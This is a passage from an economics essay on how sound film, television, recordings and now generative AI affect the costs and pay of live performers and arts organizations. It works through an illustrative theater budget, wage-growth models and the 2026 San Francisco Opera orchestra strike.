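Silent film at first created work for musicians, because cinemas needed live accompaniment. Izod's *Screen Tests*, a history of British cinema musicians, suggests that the gramophone worried them little in the mid-1920s because cinemas were hiring those whom the shrinking music halls no longer needed. In the United States, around 22,000 musicians were working in cinema pits by 1926, about a fifth of the musicians' union, according to Allegro's *Music History* (2010), an article in the magazine of the union's New York branch. The article attributes the loss of these jobs to cost. Sound equipment cost between $9,000 and $15,000, while a 15-piece orchestra could cost close to $50,000 a year, so an owner who dismissed the orchestra could recover the cost of the equipment in less than four months.

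American cinemas employed about 20,000 musicians in 1928, and 9,885 of them lost their jobs in two years. These national figures come from the *Monthly Labor Review* of August 1931, quoted in *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film. In New York City the number employed fell from 3,200 to 1,500 by 1931. In Scotland, according to union records that Izod found, 70 musicians were out of work in September 1929 and between 480 and 500 a year later.

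The Depression began in the same years, so these totals reflect two causes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) tried to separate them by studying Washington, D.C., which it believed the Depression had hurt less than any other city of its size, and where every cinema had converted to sound. The musicians' jobs ended all at once, under an agreement that the union signed with the cinema owners in October 1930.

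| Cinemas in Washington, D.C. | Musicians before the agreement | Musicians after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 large downtown houses with vaudeville | 78 | 61 |
| 5 first-class downtown houses, films only | 58 | 8 |
| 5 smaller downtown houses | 5 | 0 |
| 11 first-class neighborhood houses | 15 | 1 |
| 12 other neighborhood houses | 14 | 0 |
| 12 houses for Black audiences | 23 | 2 |
| All | 193 | 72 |

The three houses that still put on vaudeville kept 61 of their 78 musicians, while the other houses together went from 115 to 11. The counts leave out eight relief players, who also lost their work. Audiences at the vaudeville houses came partly for a live show. Elsewhere people came for the film, and a loudspeaker could supply the accompaniment. Weekly cinema attendance in the United States rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to Allegro, and a costly union campaign for live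 music did not win the public over.

Playing in a pit had seemed to be live labor because musicians had to perform in front of an audience every night. It stopped being live labor when audiences accepted a substitute. So the line between live labor and supporting work depends partly on what people think they are paying for, and it can move quickly.

The Bureau also followed 101 of the displaced white musicians. Only 11 had found full-time work in music, and 19 had part-time work such as broadcasting or teaching. Another 21 had changed occupation, 20 had left the city, 22 had no job, and the Bureau couldn't trace the other eight. New technology created some work. Cinemas promoted 34 projectionists' assistants, who had earned about $15 a week, to full operators on at least $40. One local radio station paid musicians $3,895 in all of 1929 and about $4,400 a month in 1931. But at the $80 a week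 that players earned in the large downtown houses, that monthly sum would have paid only about 13 of them. The new jobs also went mostly to other people, since displaced musicians did not usually become projectionists.

### What television did to local entertainers

Television gives the cleanest evidence because the government decided which places got it first. *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2023) uses its arrival to test a theory that the economist Sherwin Rosen published in 1981. In Rosen's theory, two mediocre comedians are a poor substitute for one good one. When a technology lets a comedian play to a whole city instead of one hall, most people choose the best, whose income rises sharply while the others lose their audience.

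In the 1940s and early 1950s, before videotape, television stations had to produce their shows live and locally. A new station let local entertainers reach a far larger audience than a theater could hold. The Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, assigned stations by fixed rules, then stopped partway through because signals were interfering with each other. Some cities therefore narrowly missed getting a station for reasons unrelated to their economies, and Koenig could compare them with the cities that got one.

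Koenig (2020) reports in a research summary, *The rise of TV shows how technological change can lead to superstar wages*, that a local television station raised pay at the 99th percentile of entertainers by about 17 percent and doubled the share of entertainers in the top 1 percent of American earners. Cities that narrowly missed out on a station had no such increase. The local gains disappeared when videotape arrived in 1956 and production moved to Los Angeles and New York. The growth in the stars' audiences is less certain, since they quadrupled according to the 2020 summary but grew nearly threefold according to a conference version of the study.

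To measure the losses, Koenig compared places that could receive a television signal with places that couldn't yet. Employment in local entertainment fell by about 13 percent where the signal arrived, and spending at county fairs fell by 5 percent. Middle-income jobs declined the most, according to the American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023). Shows that competed directly with television lost more than immersive shows unlike it. The theaters Bakker described had also survived film by offering something different.

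A 13 percent fall is much smaller than what happened to musicians in cinema pits. Television took away some of the audience for local shows, but most of those shows still needed their performers. Cinemas kept their audiences after sound film removed the need for live musicians.

### Do free recordings sell concert tickets?

Recorded music might keep people at home, or it might make them want to see the band. Online file sharing, which let fans copy songs without paying, provided a test. In *Supply Responses to Digital Distribution*, Mortimer, Nosko and Sorensen found that file sharing reduced album sales but increased small artists' live revenue, perhaps because the free copies made them better known. The effect on live revenue was negligible for large, well-known artists.

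Free copies also seem to have changed what bands charge. Between 1996 and 2003 the average price of a concert ticket rose 82 percent while consumer prices rose 17 percent, a real increase of more than 50 percent. The cost disease alone would have caused a real increase of about 15 percent, if costs had risen 2 percent a year as in Baumol's example. Krueger (2005), in *The Economics of Real Superstars*, considered the cost disease along with four other explanations, including the growing power of stars and of concert promoters, and tentatively blamed the weakening link between concerts and albums. Bands had a reason to keep tickets cheap while concerts helped to sell albums, but once fans could copy the albums, bands had to earn their money from the concerts themselves.

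Most concert revenue goes to very few artists. Econlib (2007) quotes figures from Marie Connolly and Alan Krueger in which the top 1 percent of artists took 26 percent of concert revenue in 1982 and 56 percent in 2003, while the share of the top 5 percent rose from 62 to 84 percent. A later chart reproduced in econlife (2023) puts the two shares at 60 and 85 percent around 2017. If the series are comparable, concentration rose steeply before most people had music online and only slightly afterward, so it is hard to blame free music. According to the Econlib post, the data may not include small venues, which would exaggerate the stars' share. By its count, 10 of the 15 highest-earning touring acts of 2002 dated from the baby boomers' teenage years, and their old records were still filling arenas decades later.

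Like file sharing, streaming lets people hear one more song at no extra cost, although the artist now gets a small payment. It may also promote lesser-known acts as file sharing did, but the file-sharing result isn't enough to show this, because streaming services also choose which songs to recommend. BBVA OpenMind's *The Internet's Influence on the Production and Consumption of Culture* describes recorded music, film and video as hit hardest by the internet, and live theater, dance and concerts as among the least vulnerable because people want to attend in person.

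### Baumol on the "new economy"

Baumol used "new economy" to mean the fast-growing economy that began with the Industrial Revolution. In a 2006 chapter, he still held that its growth could pay for the cost disease it caused, and he called the idea that society must cut back on the arts "a sort of money illusion". Most of the chapter deals with other problems that growth had brought to the arts, many of which he blamed on the mass media.

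Baumol was concerned about the gap between stars and everyone else. He thought mass media might have multiplied what a star's work could earn a thousandfold, while lesser performers gained much less because substitutes for them were easier to find. He was also concerned about the loss of the places where performers learn their trade. The Marx Brothers and W.C. Fields had polished their acts on the road, in front of live audiences, in vaudeville theaters that had since closed. Amateur concerts at home had mostly disappeared as well. He drew a parallel with the German and Austrian lands of the eighteenth century, where dozens of minor courts gave composers jobs and training. Baumol admitted that his account was largely impressionistic. He also cited the economist F. M. Scherer, who had used historical statistics to argue that composers who relied on the market did better work than those who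 relied on courts.

Films and albums are also easy to undercut, because they cost a great deal to make and almost nothing to copy. The producer has to spend the large sum again for each new title, while anyone who sells copies without having paid for the original can charge less. Baumol thought that in the extreme case commercial producers might partly collapse and leave the field to amateurs working for love, as had already happened with some software. He did not expect a shortage of new work, because people were writing plays and painting pictures in vast numbers, but artists lacked venues where anyone would see their work.

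### A copy needs an original

Recording, film and broadcasting all reproduced something that people had performed. The studios that put cinema orchestras out of work hired their own orchestras, but employed far fewer players, and film composers did very well. Chaplin still had to perform once for each film. Generative AI can produce a song, a voice or a scene that nobody performed, so the few jobs that recording created while destroying many others are no longer assured. Baumol mentioned experiments with computers as composers, but he discussed them as new tools for artists and didn't consider what would happen to the players.

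AI also reduces the cost of making the first copy of a work. Recording and broadcasting made further copies cheap, but the first still required expensive labor, which is why Baumol expected the mass media to eventually suffer from the cost disease. If software takes over much of that labor, recorded entertainment could keep getting cheaper for longer than film did, and theater tickets would look more expensive by comparison every year.

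The division of the gains may change as well. Rosen's theory applies when the best performer is hard to replace. Koenig pointed out that the effect disappears if two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good one. Software that imitates a competent session singer makes competent session singers easier to replace. If it does the same to stars, which it may, more of the money would go to the software's owners or stay with listeners through lower prices. But fans may care who is singing. In that case, stars would keep their advantage while the singers below them lost work, much as local entertainers did after television.

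The file-sharing result is probably the least likely to carry over to generated music. Small acts gained from free copies because people who liked a song could see the band, but a generated song usually has no band to see. A human group could still perform it live, and performers can use generative software to publicize their own shows.

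## Which costs of a theater, orchestra or museum can AI cut?

Generative AI produces songs and scenes that compete with live performance, but arts organizations also use it, mostly in the office. In the mid-1980s Baumol, in *Information Technology and the Service Sector*, counted live theater among the services that had gained from word processing and record keeping, but he called the effects "largely peripheral" and the savings negligible. Computers could store and send text, but people still had to write it. New Music USA's *William G. Baumol and You*, an essay for working musicians that predates generative AI, gave the example of a marketing email, which one click sends to thousands of people once someone has written it. Software now writes the email too, so more of the supporting work can be automated than Baumol had reason to expect.

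### Performing, rehearsing and running the show

AI saves almost nothing on live labor, which is the largest cost. Companies that use AI on stage usually add it without replacing people, so they still have to pay for the whole production. *Do you hear the robots sing?* (MacGregor 2026) describes the Royal Opera House's first festival on AI and opera, held in June 2026, and several AI operas, including *Chasing Waterfalls*, which the Semperoper in Dresden staged in 2022.

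*AI in Theatre Performs Best Offstage* (Fırtına, 2026) places the limit for AI at the start of a live actor's performance. Fırtına, who runs a municipal theater in Aydın, Turkey, recalls an actor who missed a cue, smiled at the audience and got warm applause. This argument depends on what audiences value, which may change, as it did when cinema audiences changed their minds about live orchestras. For now, directors and actors still spend weeks working out a play together.

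Computers have helped backstage for decades. In his 2006 chapter, Baumol mentioned a program by the choreographer Mimi Garrard and the artist James Seawright that composes and runs intricate lighting for dance. He presented it as a new tool for artists, not as a way to employ fewer electricians. People still have to hang the lamps, move the sets and help the cast change costumes.

### Design, writing and translation

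Zafar-Arif (2026), in *What does AI mean for the future of theatre?*, reported in November that theaters use AI mainly for marketing and are starting to use it for some design and writing. Den Nationale Scene, a theater in Bergen, Norway, advertised a comic musical about the Black Death with an AI-made poster, and its director told Kifle (2026), in *Brukte KI til å lage teaterplakat*, that the tool saves time. AI-generated posters at the Toronto Fringe started an argument on social media that spread to the Edinburgh Fringe, according to the Stageworthy podcast *Curtis Campbell has something to say about AI in the arts* (2026). The Russian director Mark Rozovsky used AI to create music for a play about Steve Jobs, according to Muz-TV's *Розовский рассказал, как в театре используют искусственный интеллект*.

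These items are a small part of a theater's budget. For example, *Our 2025-26 Season Budget*, from Forward Theater in Madison, Wisconsin, lists $18,500 for sets, $12,250 for costumes and $8,400 for playbills, against $259,765 for actors, directors and designers. An image generator can sketch a set but can't build one. Royalties to playwrights cost more, at $62,002. A theater can already avoid them by staging Chekhov, though a recent translation carries its own fee. A language model can now draft a new translation for the director and actors to revise.

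An AI-generated poster that annoys people can also cost a theater more in lost ticket sales than it saves. The average theater in TCG's *Theatre Facts 2023* (2025), a yearly report on American nonprofit theaters, took in about $858,000 from tickets. Losing 1 percent of that would cost it about $8,600, roughly what Forward Theater spends on a season's playbills.

Translation and captions seem a better target, because the words are mostly fixed in advance and the audience only needs to follow them. Stahl (2026) reported in *New smart glasses help deaf and hard of hearing theatergoers* that glasses that display captions give deaf and hard-of-hearing people another way to follow a play. But most theaters probably never paid for captions at every performance, so the glasses add a service more than they cut costs.

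### Marketing, ticketing and fundraising

Advisory Board for the Arts' *Digital & AI* reports that two-thirds of surveyed organizations use AI, nearly all of them for business purposes. Capacity, a marketing consultancy for arts organizations, surveyed 214 arts professionals for *The State of AI & the Arts 2026* (2026). Among organizations that use AI, 66 percent use it for content and communications, 45 percent for analytics and reporting, 33 percent for studying audiences, 26 percent for automating routine workflows and 25 percent for fundraising and messages to donors.

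Nearly seven in ten respondents said that AI saved them time, mostly between one and five hours a week, or 2.5 to 12.5 percent of a 40-hour week. If the invented theater's $2.5m of supporting work were all staff time and every saved hour came off the payroll, the theater would save between about $60,000 and $310,000 a year.

It would probably save less. In Capacity's survey, 58 percent don't track outcomes and only 20 percent report measurable improvements. Some of the saved time goes into checking AI's work. One respondent described spending hours verifying reports and editing copy so it wouldn't sound like AI. Others don't want to cut staff, and one hoped to move them from routine work to dealing with patrons. Another described a two-person marketing team at a $10m organization, the size of the invented theater. Two people can do more with AI, but there is little to cut from a payroll that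 small.

Ticketing probably has less clerical work left to remove because much of it has already moved online. AI may still help a theater predict who is likely to buy tickets, but that would add income rather than cut costs.

BRiGHTBLACK, a small British company run by artists, reports a much larger saving in *AI Protected Creative Practice*. It says it spent about 64 person-days in 2025 on funding applications that failed. It then built software on top of a language model to structure and improve its bids. Applications that used to take between three days and a week now often take three to five hours, a cut of almost 90 percent. At that rate, the failed bids of 2025 would have taken about eight person-days.

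These are the company's own figures, and it doesn't say how many bids its 80 percent success rate on those under £30,000 is based on. The gain may also shrink as other applicants do the same. If every applicant can write a competent bid in an afternoon, funders will get many more bids for the same amount of funding, and each applicant will have to write more of them to win as much, which could fill the 64 days again.

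BRiGHTBLACK also proposes deciding where AI belongs by considering whether speeding up a task would damage the art or protect it, a test it calls the Baumol boundary. The answer varies, since writing may be central to one artist's work and a chore for another. This boundary differs slightly from the one between live labor and supporting work, because a playwright's slow thinking is protected although no audience watches it.

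Much of the shortfall seems to come from the organizations, since current models could do far more of this office work than the surveys show them doing. Only 8 percent of arts marketers have reached the stage of building AI into their work, against 53 percent of professionals outside the arts, according to data quoted in International Arts Manager's *Arts organisations using AI more but struggling to move beyond individual experimentation*. In Capacity's survey, 91 percent of organizations offer no structured training, and 78 percent have nobody in charge of AI. Training may not take long. When BRiGHTBLACK ran a course for seven artists in Cambridge in June 2026, five of them had produced working software by the end of the first day. The few hours a week that people save now are therefore a poor guide to what they could save by 2036.

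### Museums

Much of a museum's work has to be done in person, even though it doesn't usually involve performing. A guard has to be in the gallery, and a conservator has to handle the object. AI can help more with cataloging, because a model can draft descriptions and transcribe old records for a curator to check.

Museums have been slow to try AI. *AI in Museums* (2026), an Ontario Museum Association survey with 75 responses, mostly from small and medium-sized organizations, found that 43 percent did not use AI for work and half reported low comfort with it. The museum workers in *AI Usage and Opinions in Museums* thought AI was promising mainly for administrative tasks. Some visitors object to uses beyond these, and one said in the American Alliance of Museums' *AI in Museums and Community Trust* (2026) that AI-generated content might be enough to make them stop visiting.

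Art museum directors spend 23 percent of their working time on fundraising and another 23 percent on administration and leadership, according to *Art Museum Director Survey 2025* (Harkins, Hulbert and Carroll, 2026). AI can shorten the paperwork in both, but directors still have to meet donors themselves.

### How much of the budget is supporting work?

The invented theater spends 25 percent of its budget on supporting work, which seems slightly high compared with real accounts. The 137 theaters that TCG followed through 2023 had average costs of $3.90m. Management and fundraising staff cost about $0.55m, or 14 percent, compared with $1.43m for the people who work on the program. Marketing, including its staff, cost 34 cents for each dollar of ticket income, or about $0.29m. Even if no marketing staff were already counted as management, management, fundraising and marketing total a little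 over a fifth of the budget. Other supporting work may be recorded elsewhere in the accounts, but the 25 percent assumption still seems to overstate what AI could save.

Small companies may have more to gain from AI. Forward Theater budgets $498,243 for its staff, more than for all its actors, directors, designers and crew combined. Some of the staff may direct or produce shows, so that figure may not all be for office work.

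### Why the savings wear off

A theater that saves only on supporting work is heading for asymptotic stagnancy, as film studios were, with the work it can't make more efficient taking up a growing share of its costs. *Unbalanced Growth Revisited* (Baumol, Blackman and Wolff, 1985) presented evidence of the same pattern elsewhere in the economy.

Computing was one of Baumol's examples. As hardware got cheaper during the 1970s, the share of computing budgets spent on software and other handicraft work rose from perhaps 20 percent to some 80 percent. Because these are shares of spending, part of the rise may just mean that people bought more software.

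The mechanism follows from a simple rule:

growth of total cost = sum of (each item's share of total cost × growth of that item's cost)

The invented theater starts with 60 percent of its costs in live labor, 25 percent in supporting work and 15 percent in buildings and materials. If wages rise 2 percent a year and nothing gets more productive, its total costs grow by

0.60 × 2% + 0.25 × 2% + 0.15 × 0% = 1.7%

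Now suppose AI gradually halves the cost of supporting work over ten years, compared with what it would otherwise have been. Pay still rises 2 percent a year, but the work takes almost 7 percent fewer hours each year, so its cost falls by about 4.8 percent a year. In the first year, total costs grow by

0.60 × 2% + 0.25 × (−4.8%) + 0.15 × 0% = 0%

The same rate of saving on supporting work slows the theater's cost growth less each year, because that work becomes a smaller share of the budget and live labor a larger one. By the tenth year, total costs are growing 0.7 percent a year. If the savings then stop, growth immediately returns to its original 1.7 percent.

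| Illustration, $m in today's money | Now | Year 10, no AI savings | Year 10, supporting work halved | Year 12, no further savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live labor | 6.00 | 7.31 | 7.31 | 7.61 |
| Supporting work | 2.50 | 3.05 | 1.52 | 1.59 |
| Buildings and materials | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Total costs | 10.00 | 11.86 | 10.34 | 10.69 |
| Earnings from audiences | 5.00 | 5.52 | 5.52 | 5.63 |
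| Earnings gap | 5.00 | 6.34 | 4.81 | 5.06 |

In year ten the theater spends $1.52m less than it would have without AI, and its gap is $4.81m, smaller than today's. A constant $5m a year from funders would have covered the gap throughout the decade. But the gap stops shrinking in year eight, even though supporting work is still getting cheaper, and it passes $5m again in year 12.

More powerful software mostly postpones that date. If supporting work keeps getting cheaper at the same pace after year ten, the gap passes $5m in year 16. If supporting work became completely free in year ten, the gap would pass $5m in year 26. Earnings matter at least as much. If they grew 2 percent a year instead of 1, with no further savings after year ten, the gap would not pass $5m until year 23.

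### When software can make the product

In film, television, recorded music and publishing, customers buy a file or a printed page, and software can now generate the product itself. A University of Cambridge report warned of "potential existential disruption" to Britain's creative industries, according to The Stage, a theater newspaper. In *Why ‘boring’ AI is Hollywood’s best bet*, Fear (2026) expects film studios to do best with less glamorous uses. Either way, AI can cut the cost of making the product, which it can't do in a theater.

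In the working paper *AI: A cure for Baumol's disease?* (2024), media scholars Doyle and Baumann drew on earlier research and press reports about media companies. According to their summary in CREATe's *New Research Paper* (2024), AI was taking over repetitive tasks such as research, mock-ups and tailoring content, and saving media companies money. But news written with AI needed extensive human intervention to make it accurate and coherent, and scriptwriters had to edit AI's storylines and dialogue. Doyle and Baumann concluded that making media content was still labor-intensive at its core, and so still prone to the cost disease.

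Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the evidence from that year about AI's abilities is out of date. An argument that relies on the errors of one generation of software gets weaker with each new one. But even in 2024, the fact that scripts still needed human work did not show that their labor cost couldn't keep falling. Car factories still employ people too, but the hours they spend on each car keep falling, and the question is whether the same will happen with television scripts. If an editor can supervise five scripts now and ten in a few years, the labor cost of each script falls, although a person still approves every one.

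A stagnant activity can change. Software, for example, was the handicraft part of Baumol's computing example, but language models now write a good deal of it.

AI may not reduce the cost of some human work in media. Baumol noted in 2006 that the video to publicize a new recording could cost more than a million dollars. Cheaper production may make publicity more expensive, because more songs and films would compete for the same attention. Recorded entertainment could still end up asymptotically stagnant, with stars and publicity taking up a growing share of its costs.

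Doyle and Baumann's conclusion fits live theater better than the media they studied. The hours an editor spends on each script can keep falling, but a play written for eight actors will still need eight actors next year.

### Digital performers and robots

The result for the hypothetical theater would change if live labor could shrink year after year. Coey (2025) argues that production methods can change, and that people have a strong incentive to invent substitutes for what a slow-growing sector makes.

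ABBA Voyage, an avatar show that opened in London in 2022, presents digital versions of the four singers with a live band. The digital singers were expensive to create, but they need no rehearsals or nightly pay. The show's costs resemble those of a film, although its musicians, technicians and ushers still need raises.

A digital cast works best for a long run in one building. The average theater in TCG's survey put on 8 productions and 111 performances in 2023, or about 14 performances of each. A digital cast would have to pay for itself in about two weeks, and the theater would then need another one. Even with human actors, according to Baumol, mounting a new production can cost a substantial part of what it costs to run a year of performances. AI is making digital performers cheaper to create, which reduces the number of performances they need to break even. Commercial musicals and tourist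 shows would probably reach that number long before a repertory company does.

Robots that shift scenery, hang lights or watch over galleries would also cut live labor, and audiences would probably mind them less than a digital cast. But replacing a few jobs once lowers the level of costs without stopping their growth. Even if the machines cost nothing, the invented theater would have to cut its live labor hours by about 1.6 percent every year to keep its gap level after the savings on supporting work end in year ten. If 60 people work on stage and backstage, that means about one person fewer each year for the same program. Audiences might not notice when machines replace the first few stagehands, but after that the theater would have to start cutting the cast.

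## How will AI change what performers must be paid?

The invented theater's accounts so far assume that real wages rise 2 percent a year whatever AI does to the rest of the economy. AI could easily change that rate. A theater competes for people with every other employer, so a general rise in pay raises its costs even if it never uses AI. If AI instead takes over so much work that pay stalls, performers will cost less than the accounts assume.

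### Three paths for wages

Average pay per hour equals output per hour times the labor share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. In growth rates, and roughly:

growth of real wages = growth of output per hour + growth of the labor share

If AI raises productivity growth and the labor share holds steady, pay growth rises by the same amount, and so does growth in the cost of live labor. If the labor share falls fast enough, pay does not rise and the owners of the machines get the whole gain.

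The table below shows how the theater fares under three rates of wage growth. As before, AI halves the cost of supporting work over ten years, and earnings from audiences grow half as fast as wages.

| Illustration, year 10, $m in today's money | Real wages +3% a year | +2% a year | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live labor | 8.06 | 7.31 | 6.00 |
| Supporting work | 1.68 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
| Buildings and materials | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
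| Total costs | 11.24 | 10.34 | 8.75 |
| Earnings from audiences | 5.80 | 5.52 | 5.00 |
| Earnings gap | 5.44 | 4.81 | 3.75 |
| Total costs if the theater itself never uses AI | 12.92 | 11.86 | 10.00 |

Suppose AI raises wage growth from 2 to 3 percent a year. The cost disease would then get worse even for a theater that ignores AI and changes nothing about how it operates. That theater would spend $12.92m in year ten, $1.06m more than if AI had never existed.

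A theater that does use AI spends $11.24m, still less than the $11.86m it would spend in a world without AI. But if the office savings stop in year ten and wages keep growing 3 percent a year, then in about year 17 its costs overtake what they would be in a world without AI. Wages would have to grow about 3.6 percent a year to cancel the savings within the ten years.

With no wage growth, costs fall to $8.75m and stay there. The cost disease comes from rising pay, so this theater no longer has it. But if output per hour grew 3 percent a year while real wages stood still, labor's share of national income would fall by a quarter in ten years, for example from 60 percent to about 45. People who live on wages would have no more to spend on tickets, and governments that rely on taxing pay would have less to give. The theater would be cheap to run but would depend more on people who own capital.

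### Who would get the gains?

Economists disagree about which path is likely, largely because they make different assumptions about machines and about the work that only people can do.

Coey offers a version in which labor is the only input. His imaginary economy makes only houses and code, and people want the two in equal amounts. Output per worker grows only in code. At the start, half of the workers make each. As coding gets faster, workers move into building until nearly everyone builds houses and the economy makes twice as much of both as it did at the start. Growth then stops. Real pay has also doubled, because the model has no owners of capital to take a share. If the model had theater in place of houses, performers' pay would double along with everyone else's.

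In a 2019 chapter on AI and economic growth, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage of a long process in which machines take over one task after another. As in Baumol's model, automated tasks get cheaper and account for a shrinking share of spending. Tasks that are hard to automate therefore matter more as automation spreads, and they can hold back the whole economy. Growth can still explode if AI automates everything, including research.

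In that model, machines and people each stay equally good at a given task over time, and automation advances at a pace set from outside. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, relaxed both assumptions. Either machines or people can do any given task, each with a productivity that changes over time, and firms hand the task to machines once that is cheaper. The tasks then combine into total output $Y$:

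$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}, \quad \sigma < 1$$

Here $Y_i$ is the output of task $i$, and $\sigma$ measures how easily one task can replace another. When $\sigma$ is below 1, every task is essential. If the economy had infinite output of every task but one, total output would equal the output of that one task. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links.

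Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. In American private business since 1950, the average improvement in people's own productivity, combined with every other source of growth outside the machines, came to about −0.1 percent a year. If those other sources were small too, most workers have been rather like a string quartet, doing their remaining tasks about as fast as before while their pay rose because machines did everything around them better. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that one input is shaky. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms had automated in each year, and they called the measurement "heroic".

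In one simulation, annual economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, but incomes become infinite around 2060 if the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry. In both scenarios, people who do the remaining human tasks are scarce until machines take over the last weak links, the tasks that limit total output. Their pay can rise as automation spreads, so a theater's cost disease continues at a pace that depends on how fast machines improve. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains come only when machines do the vast majority of the weak links.

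In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the economist Dominic Coey (2026) thinks this assumption explains most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies. Coey singles out the forecast that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040, which is less than 0.3 percent a year over 14 years. If all of that growth went into wages, it would add about $0.25m to the invented theater's costs by year ten, far less than the office savings. But this slow forecast extrapolates from seventy years of gradual automation, and AI has been moving much faster than that, so the forecast is better read as a low estimate than as the most likely one.

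Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can eventually do any task, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing energy or feeding people, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which can stay fixed. Computers eventually take on all bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Restrepo lists arts and crafts as examples of supplementary work and thinks people may keep performing live, because replacing them would use computing power that is worth more elsewhere.

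In the model, nobody can earn more than it would cost to have computers do the same work. If replacing an actor for one evening took $400 of computing power, no theater would pay the actor $500. The job stays human only if enough people are willing to do it for less than $400. Total output keeps growing with computing power while this ceiling on pay stays fixed, so the share of output paid to workers falls toward zero.

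Restrepo nevertheless shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. His proof is that some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce as they used to, so a competitive market can't pay them less. The proof fails if the zone and the AI economy compete for another scarce resource, such as land, though Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of such resources.

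In Restrepo's economy, then, the cost disease eventually stops, though wages may rise for a long time first. He describes two transitions. In one, computing power is scarce, and total wages climb steadily until they reach their limit. A performance gets more expensive until then, and afterward its cost stays the same while national income keeps growing. In the other, computing power is plentiful and software is the bottleneck, and a worker's pay can drop suddenly when software can do the last task that the worker's skill was useful for.

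His figures give a rough sense of timing. He puts the economy's computing capacity as of 2023 at about 10^21 operations a second and that of one human brain at 10^16 to 10^18, so all the computers together match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. Capacity has grown since then, and software can do many jobs with far less computing than a brain uses. Even so, it will probably be some time before computing power far exceeds human labor.

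These models differ on whether there will always be some necessary work that machines can't do. Performers' pay depends on what other work they could do, and hardly at all on whether theater is necessary in this sense. If nursing, building and teaching still need people, pay in those jobs will rise and theaters will have to raise pay too. If computers can do all of those jobs, theaters will face much less competition for staff.

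### Do performers' wages follow everyone else's?

All of this assumes that pay in the arts keeps pace with pay elsewhere, which is most doubtful for performers. Many earn little, hold a second job and would go on performing for less. Felton found that orchestra players got much larger raises than factory workers, and Flanagan found that players' pay followed donations, but both studied salaried musicians in large orchestras, whose position differs from that of a freelance actor.

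Suppose an actor needs $1,000 a week, earns $400 of it on stage and makes up the rest by waiting tables. At $20 an hour, that takes 30 hours. If restaurant pay rises to $24, it takes 25, leaving five more hours for auditions and rehearsals. Higher pay outside the theater has then increased the supply of acting, the reverse of what Baumol's argument requires. David Throsby's 1990s model of artists' working lives assumes this kind of preference for artistic work over other work.

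If AI instead pushed restaurant pay down to $15 an hour, the actor would need to work 40 hours there and might give up the stage. So a slump in pay elsewhere would bring some people who had lost better jobs into the theater, but it would also cut the wages that working artists use to subsidize their art.

Newcomers would spread unevenly across the arts. Someone who has lost a job in marketing can't join an opera orchestra, because the training starts in childhood. But session singers and screen actors who lose work to software can move to the stage quickly, and they would add to the competition for live jobs, as cinema musicians did after 1929. Where a union contract sets minimum pay, more people would come to each audition, but pay would not fall.

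Pay outside the theater has the most effect on what a theater must pay its non-performing staff. An electrician or an accountant can do much the same work for an ordinary employer, so a theater has to match the market for them. Performers often accept lower pay instead. Suppose performers make up half of the invented theater's live labor, and their pay grows 1 percent a year while everyone else's grows 3 percent. Costs in year ten are then $10.53m instead of $11.24m, and performers' pay has fallen 18 percent behind that of other workers.

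Such a lag can last a long time, because people who already have the job rarely leave. Ruth Lane, a cellist interviewed in *The Show Won't Go On* (Beyer, 2026), has played in the San Francisco Opera's orchestra for 35 years. The orchestra complains in its *Negotiations Updates* that its members have repeatedly accepted less than other American orchestras paid. Rushton's argument about careers applies to recruits, and a company may not notice that good recruits have stopped coming until a generation of players retires. General wages are therefore a fair guide to what a theater will pay its crew and office staff over ten years, but a poorer guide to what it will pay its actors.

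Recent contracts show no sign yet of a boom in performers' pay. The Minnesota Orchestra agreed in 2026 to raise its players' weekly salaries by 2.5 percent a year. Los Angeles Opera will raise its minimum rates by 3 percent a year for three years and 4 percent in the fourth, according to the American Guild of Musical Artists (AGMA 2026), a union of opera singers, dancers and stage staff. AGMA also won 3 percent a year at Opera Philadelphia. The largest of these opera raises is in Seattle, a technology city, at 4 percent from the first year (Cook 2026, *Highlights from AGMA's New Three-Year Agreement with Seattle Opera*).

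These raises are not adjusted for inflation. If prices rise 3 percent a year during the contracts, the real change in pay is between −0.5 and +1 percent a year, at least a percentage point below the 2 percent in the table's middle column.

### The strike at San Francisco Opera

If wealth from AI raises performers' pay, it should do so first in San Francisco. But in September 2026 the city's opera orchestra went on strike against a pay cut, its first strike since 1990.

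The dispute had been building since at least the previous round of talks. According to a statement by San Francisco Opera, the only substantive point left in those talks was whether the contract should end in July 2026 or July 2027. The company refused to commit to the longer term until it had fixed what it called an "otherwise unsustainable economic model". The players signed for the shorter term in June 2025, according to the online magazine San Francisco Classical Voice (SFCV, 2025).

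The San Francisco Opera Orchestra's contract, which ran out on July 31, 2026, guaranteed a section player at least $118,327 for a 24-week season, plus four weeks of paid vacation and a pension. According to SFCV's *San Francisco Opera Orchestra May Strike Opening Night Pending Negotiations* (2026), management said expenses had outgrown revenue for more than 60 years and the company had a structural deficit of $15m a year.

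By the musicians' account, management first proposed a 26 percent cut, which would have returned them to 2015 wages, then a 20 percent cut, and later five years of level annual earnings. Management said the last offer would raise rates of pay while gradually reducing the number of guaranteed weeks, leaving each player's yearly total about the same (Autorino, 2026, *San Francisco Opera orchestra ends strike after tentative four-year agreement*). The orchestra replied that local prices had risen 19.5 percent in five years, and that another five years like that would reduce the value of a level salary by 16 percent.

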